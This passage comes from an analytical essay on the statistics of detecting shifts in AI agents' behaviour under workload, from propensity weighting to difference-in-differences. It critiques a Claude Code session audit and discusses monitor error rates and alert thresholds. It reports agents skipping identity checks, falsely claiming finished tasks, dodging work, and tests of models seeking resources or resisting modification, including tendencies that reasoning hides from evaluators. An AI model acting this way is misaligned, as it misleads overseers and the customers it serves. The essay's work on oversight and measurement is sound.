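T × Y/e(X) − (1 − T) × Y/(1 − e(X)).

In the busy group, the 600 disputes now count as 800 and the 400 routine requests as 1,200. In the quiet group, the 200 disputes also count as 800 and the 800 routine requests as 1,200. Both groups have the same mix of work and the same skip rate, 5.2%.

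Weighting gives a wrong answer if the propensity scores are wrong. An analyst could instead build an outcome model, which predicts the skip rate for each kind of request on a busy queue, μ₁(x), and on a quiet one, μ₀(x). That model could be wrong too. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, use it in a software package for analysts at Netflix. For each request, the analyst computes

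μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + T × (Y − μ₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − T) × (Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − e(X))

and averages the results. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the other two use the prediction errors to correct it.

Suppose the outcome model ignores the type of request and predicts 6.8% for every request on a busy queue and 3.6% for every request on a quiet one, an effect of 3.2 points. If the propensity scores are correct, each correction subtracts 1.6 points and the estimate is zero, which is correct. If the outcome model is correct but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity score to 0.5, the prediction errors average out to zero and the estimate is again correct. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right.

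All three methods, including the doubly robust one, assume that among requests with the same recorded features, the state of the queue is unrelated to the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0). If angry customers write in busy hours and the records don't capture anger, the doubly robust estimate will be wrong even if both of its models fit the records perfectly.

### Requests that appear on only one side

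These methods also need overlap, meaning every kind of request must have some chance of occurring under either condition (0 < e(x) < 1). If the retailer handles disputes only in busy hours, the records contain no information about how agents would handle one in a quiet hour. A model can still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from routine requests.

Weighting also becomes unreliable when a kind of request rarely meets one of the conditions. If only 1% of a certain kind of request meets a busy queue, each of those few requests gets a weight of 100, so one skipped check can change the whole estimate. A common remedy is to drop requests with scores near 0 or 1, which limits the estimate to the kinds of request that could plausibly have met either condition. Chou and colleagues instruct their software to keep only requests with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 when overlap is poor. The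 software also checks balance by testing whether the average of each feature differs between the two groups by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

Checking whether the groups are comparable can change the estimate a lot. Netflix wanted to know whether a new type of entertainment made members more likely to keep subscribing. The first people to try something new tend to be unusual, and most members had a tiny estimated chance of trying it. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fitted a regression with the relevant controls and wrote a polished report. When the same model used a package that checked overlap between the groups and dropped extreme cases, the estimated effect was only a quarter as large.

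A well-known study of job training shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. A randomized experiment found that the program raised participants' yearly earnings by an average of $1,794. But participants earned $15,205 less than people in one national survey and $8,498 less than people in another, so an analyst without the experiment could have concluded that the training greatly reduced earnings.

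Chou and colleagues tested their package on disguised versions of these data. Its median error was 19% with one survey and 52% with the other. In the harder case, the overlap was so poor that the package did not approve its estimate in 19 of 20 runs.

### Searching for confounders that nobody recorded

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero. If an analyst finds an effect anyway, the method or the data is flawed. For example, an agent's backlog cannot change the first message a customer wrote before joining the queue. If busy-hour messages are still longer or angrier than quiet-hour messages after adjustment, the two groups of requests still differ.

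Tomorrow's backlog can serve as another negative control, since it cannot cause today's skipped checks. Backlogs often last for days, so the analyst has to compare days with similar backlogs today but different ones tomorrow. If skipped checks are still associated with a longer backlog tomorrow, either poor work is creating the backlog or an unrecorded factor is affecting both. Finding no association rules out a hidden confounder only if that confounder would also have affected tomorrow's backlog.

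Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. Suppose an analyst has adjusted for everything in the records and still finds a gap of 3.2 points. Imagine a hidden feature, such as an angry customer, that raises the chance of a skipped check by γ points on both busy and quiet queues. If it is present in a share p₁ of busy requests and p₀ of quiet ones, it creates a false gap of

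γ × (p₁ − p₀).

If angry customers send 30% of the requests busy agents receive and 10% of those quiet agents receive, anger would have to raise the skip rate by 16 percentage points to explain the whole gap. If the shares are 50% and 10%, an increase of 8 points would be enough.

The analyst then has to judge whether such a confounder is plausible by comparing it with the recorded features. In the invented example, disputes raise the skip rate by 8 points and are 40 points more common in busy hours. A hidden feature as important as the type of request would be enough to explain the gap, so the analyst shouldn't rely much on that gap. The calculation cannot show whether the hidden feature exists.

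### The Claude Code audit

In April 2026, two engineers used session records to argue that server load was making an agent worse. Ben Vanik published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), the full report behind Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Claude Opus 4.6 itself wrote the report from the logs. Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, had posted the analysis on GitHub, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

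The records ran from January 30 to April 1 and covered four software projects. The agent read 6.6 files per edit until February 12, and 2.0 from March 8 to 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The estimated median length of its reasoning also fell, from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 late in the month.

Users had speculated that Claude got worse during American working hours, so the report compared reasoning by time of day. Up to March 7, the median was about 553 characters between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Pacific time, and 607 between 6 p.m. and 5 a.m. After that, it was 589 during working hours and 485 in the off-peak hours, the opposite of what the users expected. The report then looked at individual hours, including these:

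| Hour (Pacific time) | Estimated median reasoning, in characters | Blocks of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | 3,281 | 13 |
| 6 a.m. | 1,704 | 50 |
| 11 a.m. | 488 | 454 |
| 1 p.m. | 825 | 559 |
| 5 p.m. | 423 | 664 |
| 7 p.m. | 373 | 1,031 |
| 9 p.m. | 411 | 1,199 |
| 11 p.m. | 988 | 532 |

Vanik and Laurenzo's report describes the low points at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. as times of peak internet use. It concludes that the pattern is "consistent with a load-sensitive allocation system rather than a fixed budget", that is, with Anthropic rationing reasoning when its servers were busy.

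### Does the time of day show rationing?

The hourly figures give little support to this conclusion. The full report lists 20 hours, so some would be low by chance, and its explanation came only after the low hours were known. If the lowest hours had been 11 a.m. and 2 p.m., the original theory about working hours would have fitted them just as well.

The report also argues that time of day did not matter before March 8, when Anthropic was allowing plenty of reasoning. But the medians from that period, 553 and 607 characters, are about as low as the later ones. Most of that period's blocks evidently came from the weeks after reasoning had fallen. The claim that hours became more variable is also weak. The highest hourly median was 2.6 times the lowest in the earlier period and 8.8 times in the later one, but the later figure is also 2.6 without the 63 blocks at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m.

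Nobody measured server load, either. The hour of day stood in for it, but the hour can also affect what work a person gives an agent. If Vanik and Laurenzo's agents did simpler work in the evening, they would have needed less reasoning then. Load can be measured directly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) tracked requests to hosted models and found a peak around 3–4 p.m. and a lower plateau in the evening. Those figures come from other services, so they can't show when Anthropic's servers were busy.

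### What else could explain the decline?

The fall in reads per edit is much larger than the hourly differences, but it has several possible causes. The user went from running 1–3 sessions at a time in February to 5–10 or more in early March, and from working on two parts of one project to ten projects. New projects bring different tasks, and a person supervising ten sessions has less time to guide each one. Also, 26% of requests in March came from subagents, which other agents start to do research or review. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the records could show an edit without a preceding read.

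Poor work and heavy use also contributed to each other. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, although the user typed about the same number of prompts. The report attributes a five- to tenfold increase to more sessions, and much of the rest to failed attempts and corrections. An analyst who simply compared days with many requests and days with few would have mistaken some effects of poor work for its cause.

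The report has no comparison group, such as another user who kept working in the same way, and no test of the agent on the same task in February and March. The early baseline is also small. Judging from the percentages, it covers about 1,160 edits up to February 12, compared with about 14,900 between March 8 and 23. The ratio also fell from 21.8 in the first few days of records to 6.3 a week later, within the period that the report treats as normal. The user had lost most of the January records, which could have shown whether such swings were common.

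The report estimated the length of the reasoning from an encrypted signature that accompanies each block, because Anthropic had begun to hide the reasoning text in March. Signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks that contained both. However, McCanna's *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* points out that the visible text is only a summary of the reasoning. After March 12, the records contained no visible text to confirm that the relationship still held.

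The report's most striking number is also its weakest evidence: a script caught the agent trying to stop or avoid responsibility 173 times after March 8, and never before. The script looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?" The user wrote it in response to these incidents, adding each phrase after the agent had used it. Because the script didn't exist in the earlier period, the count of zero doesn't show how often the agent used those phrases then. Running the finished script on the old records would have given a fairer comparison, although it would still tend to find more matches in the bad period because the phrases came from there.

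### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much the model reasoned. He named two other changes that would have affected how much it reasoned. On February 9, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason, and on March 3 the default effort became "medium". Both changes applied at all hours, so they could explain a general decline even if reasoning was not rationed by load.

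In a later reply about another user's complaint, Cherny examined five transcripts. The model had made things up on turns where it did no reasoning and was correct on turns with deep reasoning. This supports the link between less reasoning and worse work, but there were only five transcripts, and the user chose them because they went wrong.

Anthropic had already denied the broader accusation, that it deliberately reduces model quality, in September 2025 after an earlier wave of complaints. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the latest problems had not affected the system that serves them.

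These statements come from a company with an interest in the answer, and they concern deliberate policy, so they don't rule out accidental effects of load. Anthropic also told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure "particularly at peak hours" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). That made it reasonable to suspect rationing, but it is not evidence that the model reasoned less at those hours.

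Vanik and Laurenzo were right that something had changed. Their records showed a shift in what the agent did, which is better evidence than users' impressions, and Anthropic later confirmed that product changes had made Claude Code worse. They were also right that reasoning had fallen before Anthropic began to hide it. They published the hourly sample sizes and described the increase in sessions, which let readers challenge the conclusion about load.

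### A better test of time of day

An analyst can remove differences in the work by giving a model the same task at every hour. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. They found daily and weekly rhythms that together moved the average score by about 14% of the scale.

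The evidence for these rhythms is weaker than that figure suggests. The test examined almost 90 possible frequencies, and each had a 5% chance of appearing significant if there was no rhythm. Six frequencies appeared significant, when about four would be expected to by chance. Tschisgale and Wulff did not measure server load and make no causal claim about it. They propose running the same test on a model hosted on a private machine, where other users create no load. The rhythms should weaken or disappear there if load causes them.

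## How is behavior measured, and how small a change can be detected?

An operator can measure agents' behavior by counting events in session records, by having a monitor label the sessions, or by giving agents the same test task under different conditions. Every measure has some error, which biases a comparison between busy and quiet hours if it is more common in the busy ones. Even with a perfect measure, detecting a small change takes a lot of data. An analyst needs about 13,800 sessions in each group to detect a rise in skipped checks from 2% to 2.5%.

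### Events, labels and test tasks

An event is something the records show directly, such as a refund with no identity lookup before it, or an edit to a file the agent had not read. A simple program can find such events, and it applies the same rule at every hour. But the same action can look different in different harnesses. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyzed 143,209 runs of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 used a built-in reading tool for 90.5% of its reads in Claude Code, but for only 5.5% in a more generic harness, where agents rely heavily on shell commands. A program that looked only for the built-in tool would wrongly report that agents in the generic harness edited most files without reading them.

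Badertdinov and Golubev wrote rules to classify many kinds of commands, and checked them on 500 actions against labels that at least five of six AI models agreed on. The rules matched the label for the main type of action 82.4% of the time, but the label for the kind of change made to a file only 68.8%. They deliberately included unusual actions in the sample, so the rules may do better on ordinary ones.

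Event counts also don't show why an agent acted. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of software written entirely by AI, searched Claude Code's logs for a failed test followed by an edit and a passing test, a sequence that suggests the agent fixed its own bug. But the agent sometimes produced the same sequence by breaking the code on purpose to confirm that a test would catch the problem. The logs also repeated earlier events after each compaction. Unless an analyst removes the copies, counts will be too high in long sessions, and long sessions may be more common on busy queues.

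A monitor can judge things that no simple rule captures, such as whether an agent misled a customer, but it can be unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether language models could spot agents that said they had finished a task when they had not. On τ²-bench, no model scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored 0.83. In some parts of the benchmark, agents claimed success in almost half of their failures, so an agent's statement that it verified a customer is weaker evidence than a lookup in the record.

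An operator can also insert the same test request into live work at different times. For example, an invented customer could ask for a refund to a new card without giving a zip code. Like Tschisgale and Wulff's repeated physics question, this keeps the task constant. But the result covers only that request, and an agent that recognizes the test may be more careful than usual. The request also stays in the agent's context, so the operator should end the session afterwards or run the test in a copy. Asking the agent what it would do is easier but less informative, since Ozer and Nti found that stated willingness to take shortcuts barely predicted cheating.

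### How a monitor can create a difference

Suppose agents skip the identity check in 2% of sessions. The monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The measured rate is

(0.02 × 0.80) + (0.98 × 0.01) = 2.58%.

On a busy queue, transcripts may be longer and contain more retries and complaints. If these push false alarms up to 1.5%, the measured rate becomes

(0.02 × 0.80) + (0.98 × 0.015) = 3.07%.

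The measured rate has risen by about half a point, although the agents behave exactly as before.

Harness messages may cause extra false alarms. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a drift detector for coding agents that often reacted to automatic notifications instead of to what users wrote. Filtering out these notifications cut false alarms by an estimated 80% in Wang's own sessions. If a harness sends more notifications when the queue is long, a monitor with this weakness will raise more false alarms at those times.

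Monitor errors can also hide a real change. All four detectors in *StepShield* (2026), a study of how soon monitors catch misbehaving agents, did worse on longer runs. If the retailer's monitor caught only 60% of skipped checks on the busy queue, with false alarms still at 1%, a true rate of 2.7% would produce a measured rate of about 2.58%, the same as on the quiet queue.

If a judge's errors are the same before and after a change, they don't create a false difference, but they do shrink a real one. With the monitor in the example, a true rise of 0.5 points appears as a rise of about 0.4. Kaplan (2026) is therefore partly right to argue, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, that such errors cancel.

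A judge's error rates may also differ between the groups being compared. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's labels put it 12.7 points behind. That judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing queues.

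### Correcting the rate with human labels

If people label a random sample of sessions, the analyst can estimate how often the monitor is wrong and correct for it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of cases caught − false-alarm rate).

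For the quiet queue, this gives (2.58 − 1)/(80 − 1) = 2%, which is correct. Using the same error rates for the busy queue would give (3.07 − 1)/(80 − 1) = 2.6% and increase the false difference. Using the busy queue's own false-alarm rate gives (3.07 − 1.5)/(80 − 1.5) = 2%. People therefore need to label a sample from each queue, ideally without knowing which queue a session came from. In Fiedler's biology test, applying one correction to both models turned Gemma's 4.8-point lead into an apparent 33-point deficit.

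The size of the labeled sample limits the precision of the corrected rate, however many sessions the monitor reads. Suppose people label 1,000 random sessions from the quiet queue. About 20 will contain a skipped check, and the monitor will wrongly flag about 10 of the others. These are too few cases to estimate the monitor's error rates precisely. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected rate a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points in either direction. The human labels alone would give about the same margin, so the monitor doesn't improve the precision here.

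Prediction-powered inference uses the same 1,000 labels more efficiently. It starts from the rate that people found in the sample, then adjusts it if the monitor flagged a higher or lower share of the sampled sessions than of all sessions. In the example, the best version of this method would reduce the margin to about 0.6 points. Prediction-powered inference was also the only method that clearly got the direction right in Fiedler's biology test, although it overstated Gemma's lead.

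Another option is to label more of the flagged sessions. In the quiet queue, the monitor flags 2.58% of sessions, and well over half of those contain a skipped check. If people label random samples of 170 flagged and 830 unflagged sessions, and the analyst weights each group by its share of all sessions, the margin falls to just under 0.5 points. That is still about as large as the rise from 2% to 2.5% that the operator wants to detect.

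### A test checked against known shifts

Kaplan checked a set of test questions for two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, much as a laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and by weighing objects of known mass. Thirty questions tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions came in six paraphrases. A third set contained 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases. A separate language model labeled the replies.

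For the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice. Nothing changed between the two runs, so any difference was noise. On the questions about resources and influence, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Kaplan then created shifts of different sizes by training copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions. For some copies, all the training answers were correct, and for others, a set share was subtly harmful. Kaplan mainly compared the copies trained on harmful answers with those trained only on correct ones, because any extra training can change a model's behavior.

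For the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the shift had to be about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama or for Qwen without reasoning. For the harmful requests, it had to be 11 to 23 points. Questions like these can therefore reveal a large change in a model's tendencies, but not a half-point rise in skipped checks.

Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and only 2% to 16% came from the labeling model. Asking more questions would therefore have improved precision more than using a better labeling model. Readings of the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so it is better to compare conditions on the same server where possible. An overall score can hide a change in a single tendency. In a preliminary run, the average across seven tendencies barely changed, while the score for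 declining extra resources and influence fell by about 18 points.

### When reasoning hides a shift

When the copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers reasoned before answering, it scored only 1.2 points lower on the questions about resources and influence than the copy trained on correct answers. That difference could easily be chance. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points, though the weights were the same. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the gap from about 21 points to 5.

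It isn't clear why. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training more influence on the answer.

Operators have good reasons to shorten reasoning. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort because long reasoning sometimes made the interface seem frozen, and reversed the change after users complained. If a harness shortens reasoning whenever the queue is long, an agent could pass every test in quiet hours and show a harmful tendency only in busy ones. The backlog would then be exposing a tendency that training had created. Operators should therefore test agents at every reasoning setting they use in deployment.

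Shorter reasoning can also change how an agent does ordinary work. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed its changes after its last edit in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at the highest effort.

Kaplan's training changed the models' weights, so working conditions did not cause these shifts. Kaplan also ran a test closer to the effect of working conditions, leaving the weights unchanged and putting 100 harmful medical answers into the conversation as if Qwen had given them. Qwen's later answers shifted by less than 1 point. But Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden most of the effect of harmful training. The one visible effect of the harmful examples was that Qwen left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it used up its tokens on reasoning. With correct examples, it answered all of them. An analyst who scored only the answers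 would have missed this difference.

### How many sessions are enough?

The number of sessions an analyst needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 2% to 2.5%, n is about 13,800. For a rise from 2% to 2.25%, it is about 52,000, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of sessions.

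This calculation assumes a perfect measure. With a monitor that catches 80% of cases and has a 1% false alarm rate, the rates to compare are 2.58% and 2.98%, and n rises to about 27,200. The monitor's errors nearly double the data the analyst needs, even though its error rates are the same in both groups.

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent. In practice, sessions on the same queue on the same afternoon may share a slow lookup tool, a software version or a wave of similar complaints. If sessions come in clusters of m with correlation ρ, and each cluster is entirely busy or entirely quiet, the analyst has to multiply n by

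1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With clusters of 50 sessions and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so detecting the rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 27,300 sessions per group, even with a perfect measure. Kaplan's paraphrases had a similar effect, multiplying the variance by up to three, because a model tends to answer different versions of a question alike. Kaplan therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, and an analyst can resample whole afternoons in the same way.

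Large clusters add little information for their size. With a correlation of 0.02 between sessions in the same afternoon, 10,000 sessions from one afternoon provide only about as much information as 50 independent sessions. If every afternoon were either busy or quiet throughout, the retailer would need more than 270 afternoons of each kind to detect the half-point rise. Comparing busy and quiet hours within the same afternoon may take far fewer, because a slow tool or a new software version would affect both.

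### Violations that almost never happen

The monitor OpenAI uses to review its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because employees were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

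If there were 20 million sessions, about 1 in 20,000 had a moderate alert. Detecting a doubling of that rate would require about 471,000 sessions in each group, with only about 24 alerts expected in one group and 47 in the other. OpenAI has enough sessions for this, but a retailer with 3,000 a day would need most of a year to collect that many.

False alarms are also a bigger problem when violations are rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 session in 1,000 would produce 20,000 false alerts in 20 million sessions, far more than OpenAI's total. A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but usually misses more real violations.

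When an event never occurs in n independent sessions, its rate is probably below 3/n. The rate of top-level alerts here is therefore probably below 3 in 20 million, but serious misbehavior could be more common if the monitor misses cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but this check leaves out incidents that employees didn't notice.

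Labeling random sessions wouldn't solve this problem, because if violations occur in 1 in 20,000 sessions, a sample of 10,000 would contain half a violation on average. Planting known violations is more practical, but it shows only how well the monitor detects the kinds of violations people thought to plant. An operator can also study a more common warning sign, such as repeated attempts to get around an "access denied" error, but workload might affect the warning sign and the serious violation differently.

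### Watching every queue every day

Early detection requires frequent testing. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. But an operator who tests 10 behaviors on 200 queues every day runs 2,000 daily tests, and at the 5% significance level about 100 of them will give false alarms even if nothing has changed.

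Badertdinov and Golubev saw the same problem on a small scale when they split runs of the same coding agent into two random halves. Each of their three main measures differed significantly between the halves in about 6% of splits, but at least one of their six measures in all did so in 30.5%.

One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual procedure comes from Benjamini and Hochberg. For each test, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed, and ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. To keep the false share at 10%, the analyst finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than

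k × 0.10 / 2,000,

and raises an alarm for the first k results. If k is 40, the cutoff is 0.002, and on average no more than about 4 of the 40 alarms should be false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones. The price is lower sensitivity. Detecting a given change at a cutoff of 0.002 takes about twice as many sessions as at 0.05.

Repeatedly testing data as it accumulates also raises the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who tests after each of ten equal batches of sessions, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. More checks raise the chance further.

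Anytime-valid methods let an analyst check as often as they like. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for catching unexpected problems in AI products. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses an anytime-valid method that works like a series of bets.

Suppose the normal skip rate is 2% and the analyst wants to know if it has risen to 4%. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1. After each session with a skipped check, the money doubles, because a skipped check is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%. After each session without one, it is multiplied by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%. If the true rate is still 2%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

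(0.02 × 2) + (0.98 × 0.96/0.98) = 1.

Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The analyst can therefore check after every session and raise an alarm at $20, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. If the rate has risen to 4%, the alarm will come after roughly 380 sessions on average.

The analyst can also place a separate bet against each possible skip rate and keep the rates whose bets have not yet reached $20. These rates form a confidence sequence, a range that is updated as data arrive and has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every check. At any one check, this range is wider than an ordinary 95% interval. The simple version also assumes that each new session has the same 2% chance of a skipped check, whatever happened before. A faulty tool that affects a whole afternoon can therefore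 trigger an alarm unrelated to workload.

Across 2,000 such bets, the operator should expect at most 100 false alarms in total, instead of 100 every day. Raising the threshold from $20 to $400 would reduce that to at most 5, but a real change would take about twice as long to detect.

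## What can be learned when a change reaches some queues and not others?

When a change reaches one queue but not another, an operator can use the second queue to estimate what would have happened in the first without the change. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of stable differences between the queues and of anything that affects both equally, but it gives a wrong answer if the gap between the queues would have changed anyway. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) trace the method to the 1840s and count John Snow's 1855 work on cholera among its first uses.

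### Two queues and two weeks

Suppose the retailer's warehouse software fails and cancels thousands of orders. Refund requests pour in, and agents on the refund queue skip the identity check on 7.0% of requests the following week, up from 4.0% the week before. Agents must also verify identity on the address-change queue, which the outage doesn't affect. Their skip rate there rises from 3.0% to 4.5% over the same two weeks.

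Comparing the refund queue with its own past gives an increase of 3.0 points, but that includes whatever made agents on the other queue more careless. Comparing the two queues after the outage gives 2.5 points, but 1.0 point of that gap existed before. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(7.0 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 3.0) = 1.5 percentage points.

In general, with Ȳ for the average outcome, R for the affected queue and A for the comparison queue, the estimate is

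(Ȳ_R,after − Ȳ_R,before) − (Ȳ_A,after − Ȳ_A,before).

This equals the effect of the flood on the refund queue if the two queues would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In the notation of potential outcomes, where Y(0) is the outcome without the flood, this parallel-trends assumption is

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | refunds] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | address changes].

In the example, the assumption is that the refund queue would have reached 5.5% without the flood. The queues don't need to have the same skip rate, or stable ones. But nobody can observe the 5.5%, so the analyst has to argue for it.

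The argument that workload changed the agents' behavior is easier to make when the cause of the flood of work had nothing to do with how they were behaving, as is probably true of a warehouse failure. If an operator instead took agents away from queues where skip rates had been unusually low that week, those rates would probably have risen again whatever the workload.

The flood also must not affect agents before the date the analyst assigns to it. If the operator expected the outage and told refund agents to work faster, the effect would begin with that instruction, so the "after" period should begin then too.

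Difference-in-differences combines four noisy rates instead of two, so detecting an effect of a given size takes about twice as many sessions in each of its four groups as a simple comparison needs in each of its two. A long record from before the change reduces the number of sessions needed after it.

### Points or ratios?

The estimate of 1.5 points assumes that, without the flood, the skip rate would have risen by the same number of percentage points in the queues. But the rise could instead have been proportional. The skip rate for address changes rose by half. If the refund rate would have done the same without the flood, it would have reached 6.0%, and the flood added only 1.0 point. The two calculations can even give effects in opposite directions. If the refund rate had reached 5.8%, the flood would have raised it by 0.3 points according to the first calculation and lowered it by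 0.2 points according to the second.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, showed that the choice of scale makes no difference essentially only when the condition was assigned at random among some of the units and, for the rest, the whole distribution of outcomes without the condition was stable over time. That is unlikely for two queues whose skip rates were both rising.

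It is better to choose the scale before seeing the result, based on what probably moved both queues. A broken lookup tool that made the check impossible on 1.5% of requests would add about the same number of points to each rate. A prompt change that made every agent 50% more likely to skip the check would multiply both rates by 1.5. If the analyst can't tell which kind of effect is more likely, it makes sense to report both results. A comparison queue that also started at 4.0% would avoid the problem, because both calculations would give the same answer.

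How the analyst averages results can matter just as much. Baker and colleagues' guide uses the example of Medicaid, the US public health insurance program that some states expanded in 2014. The estimated effect of the expansion in that year was 0.1 more adult deaths per 100,000 when every county counted equally, but 2.6 fewer when counties were weighted by population. An operator with many queues likewise has to decide whether to estimate the effect on the average queue or on the average request.

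### The weeks before the flood

An event study repeats the calculation for every week, using the last week before the change as the baseline. Here are some invented figures for the two queues:

| Week | Refunds | Address changes | Estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | 3.7% | 2.9% | −0.2 |
| Three weeks before | 4.1% | 2.9% | +0.2 |
| Two weeks before | 3.8% | 3.1% | −0.3 |
| Last week before | 4.0% | 3.0% | 0 (baseline) |
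| First week after | 7.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 |
| Second week after | 6.1% | 4.4% | +0.7 |

Analysts usually plot the last column. If the estimates had climbed steadily before the outage, the queues would already have been drifting apart, and the 1.5 points could be part of that drift. Here the estimates before the outage move up and down around zero, which makes that explanation less likely. The plot also shows whether the effect fades as agents clear the backlog.

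However, similar trends before a change don't prove that they would have stayed similar without it. The data may also be too noisy to reveal a difference. In the Medicaid example, none of the estimates for the years before 2014 differed significantly from zero, yet their average, about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, was larger than all but one of the estimates for the years after. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against judging from the plot alone that the trends are parallel.

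### How far could the queues have diverged?

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) replaces the assumption that trends were exactly parallel with a limit on how far they could have diverged. One version limits the week-to-week divergence after the change to M times the largest seen before it.

In the table, the largest weekly divergence before the outage was 0.5 points, when the estimate went from +0.2 to −0.3. The effect in the first week lies between 1.0 and 2.0 points if M is 1, and between 0.5 and 2.5 if M is 2. The range reaches zero only when M is 3, so someone who doubts that the flood had any effect has to believe that, even without the flood, the queues would have diverged three times as much that week as in any earlier one.

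By the second week, the queues have had two weeks to diverge. With M at 1, the range is 0.7 ± 1.0 points, or −0.3 to 1.7. This includes zero, so the effect may already have disappeared.

These ranges leave out sampling noise, and including it can make them much wider. For Medicaid in 2014, setting M to 1 gives a range from 6.6 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 1.4 more. With noise included, the range is 11.1 fewer to 5.1 more, which is too wide to learn much about the effect. Rambachan and Roth's software package, HonestDiD, does these calculations. For queues that were already drifting apart steadily, it also has a version that limits how quickly the slope of that drift can change.

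Basing the limit on earlier weeks can make the range too narrow. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that this can happen when trends before a change are uninformative, because they can be small even though the later divergence is large. This is a concern for outages because four ordinary weeks may be a poor guide to a week when tools failed and managers improvised. An operator who has records of earlier outages could set the limit from those instead.

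### When the flood changes more than the workload

A surge can change the mix of requests. Suppose, as before, that agents skip the check on 10% of refunds to a new card and 2% of other refunds. If new-card refunds grow from 25% of the queue to about 44%, that alone raises the skip rate by 1.5 percentage points, which would account for the entire estimate.

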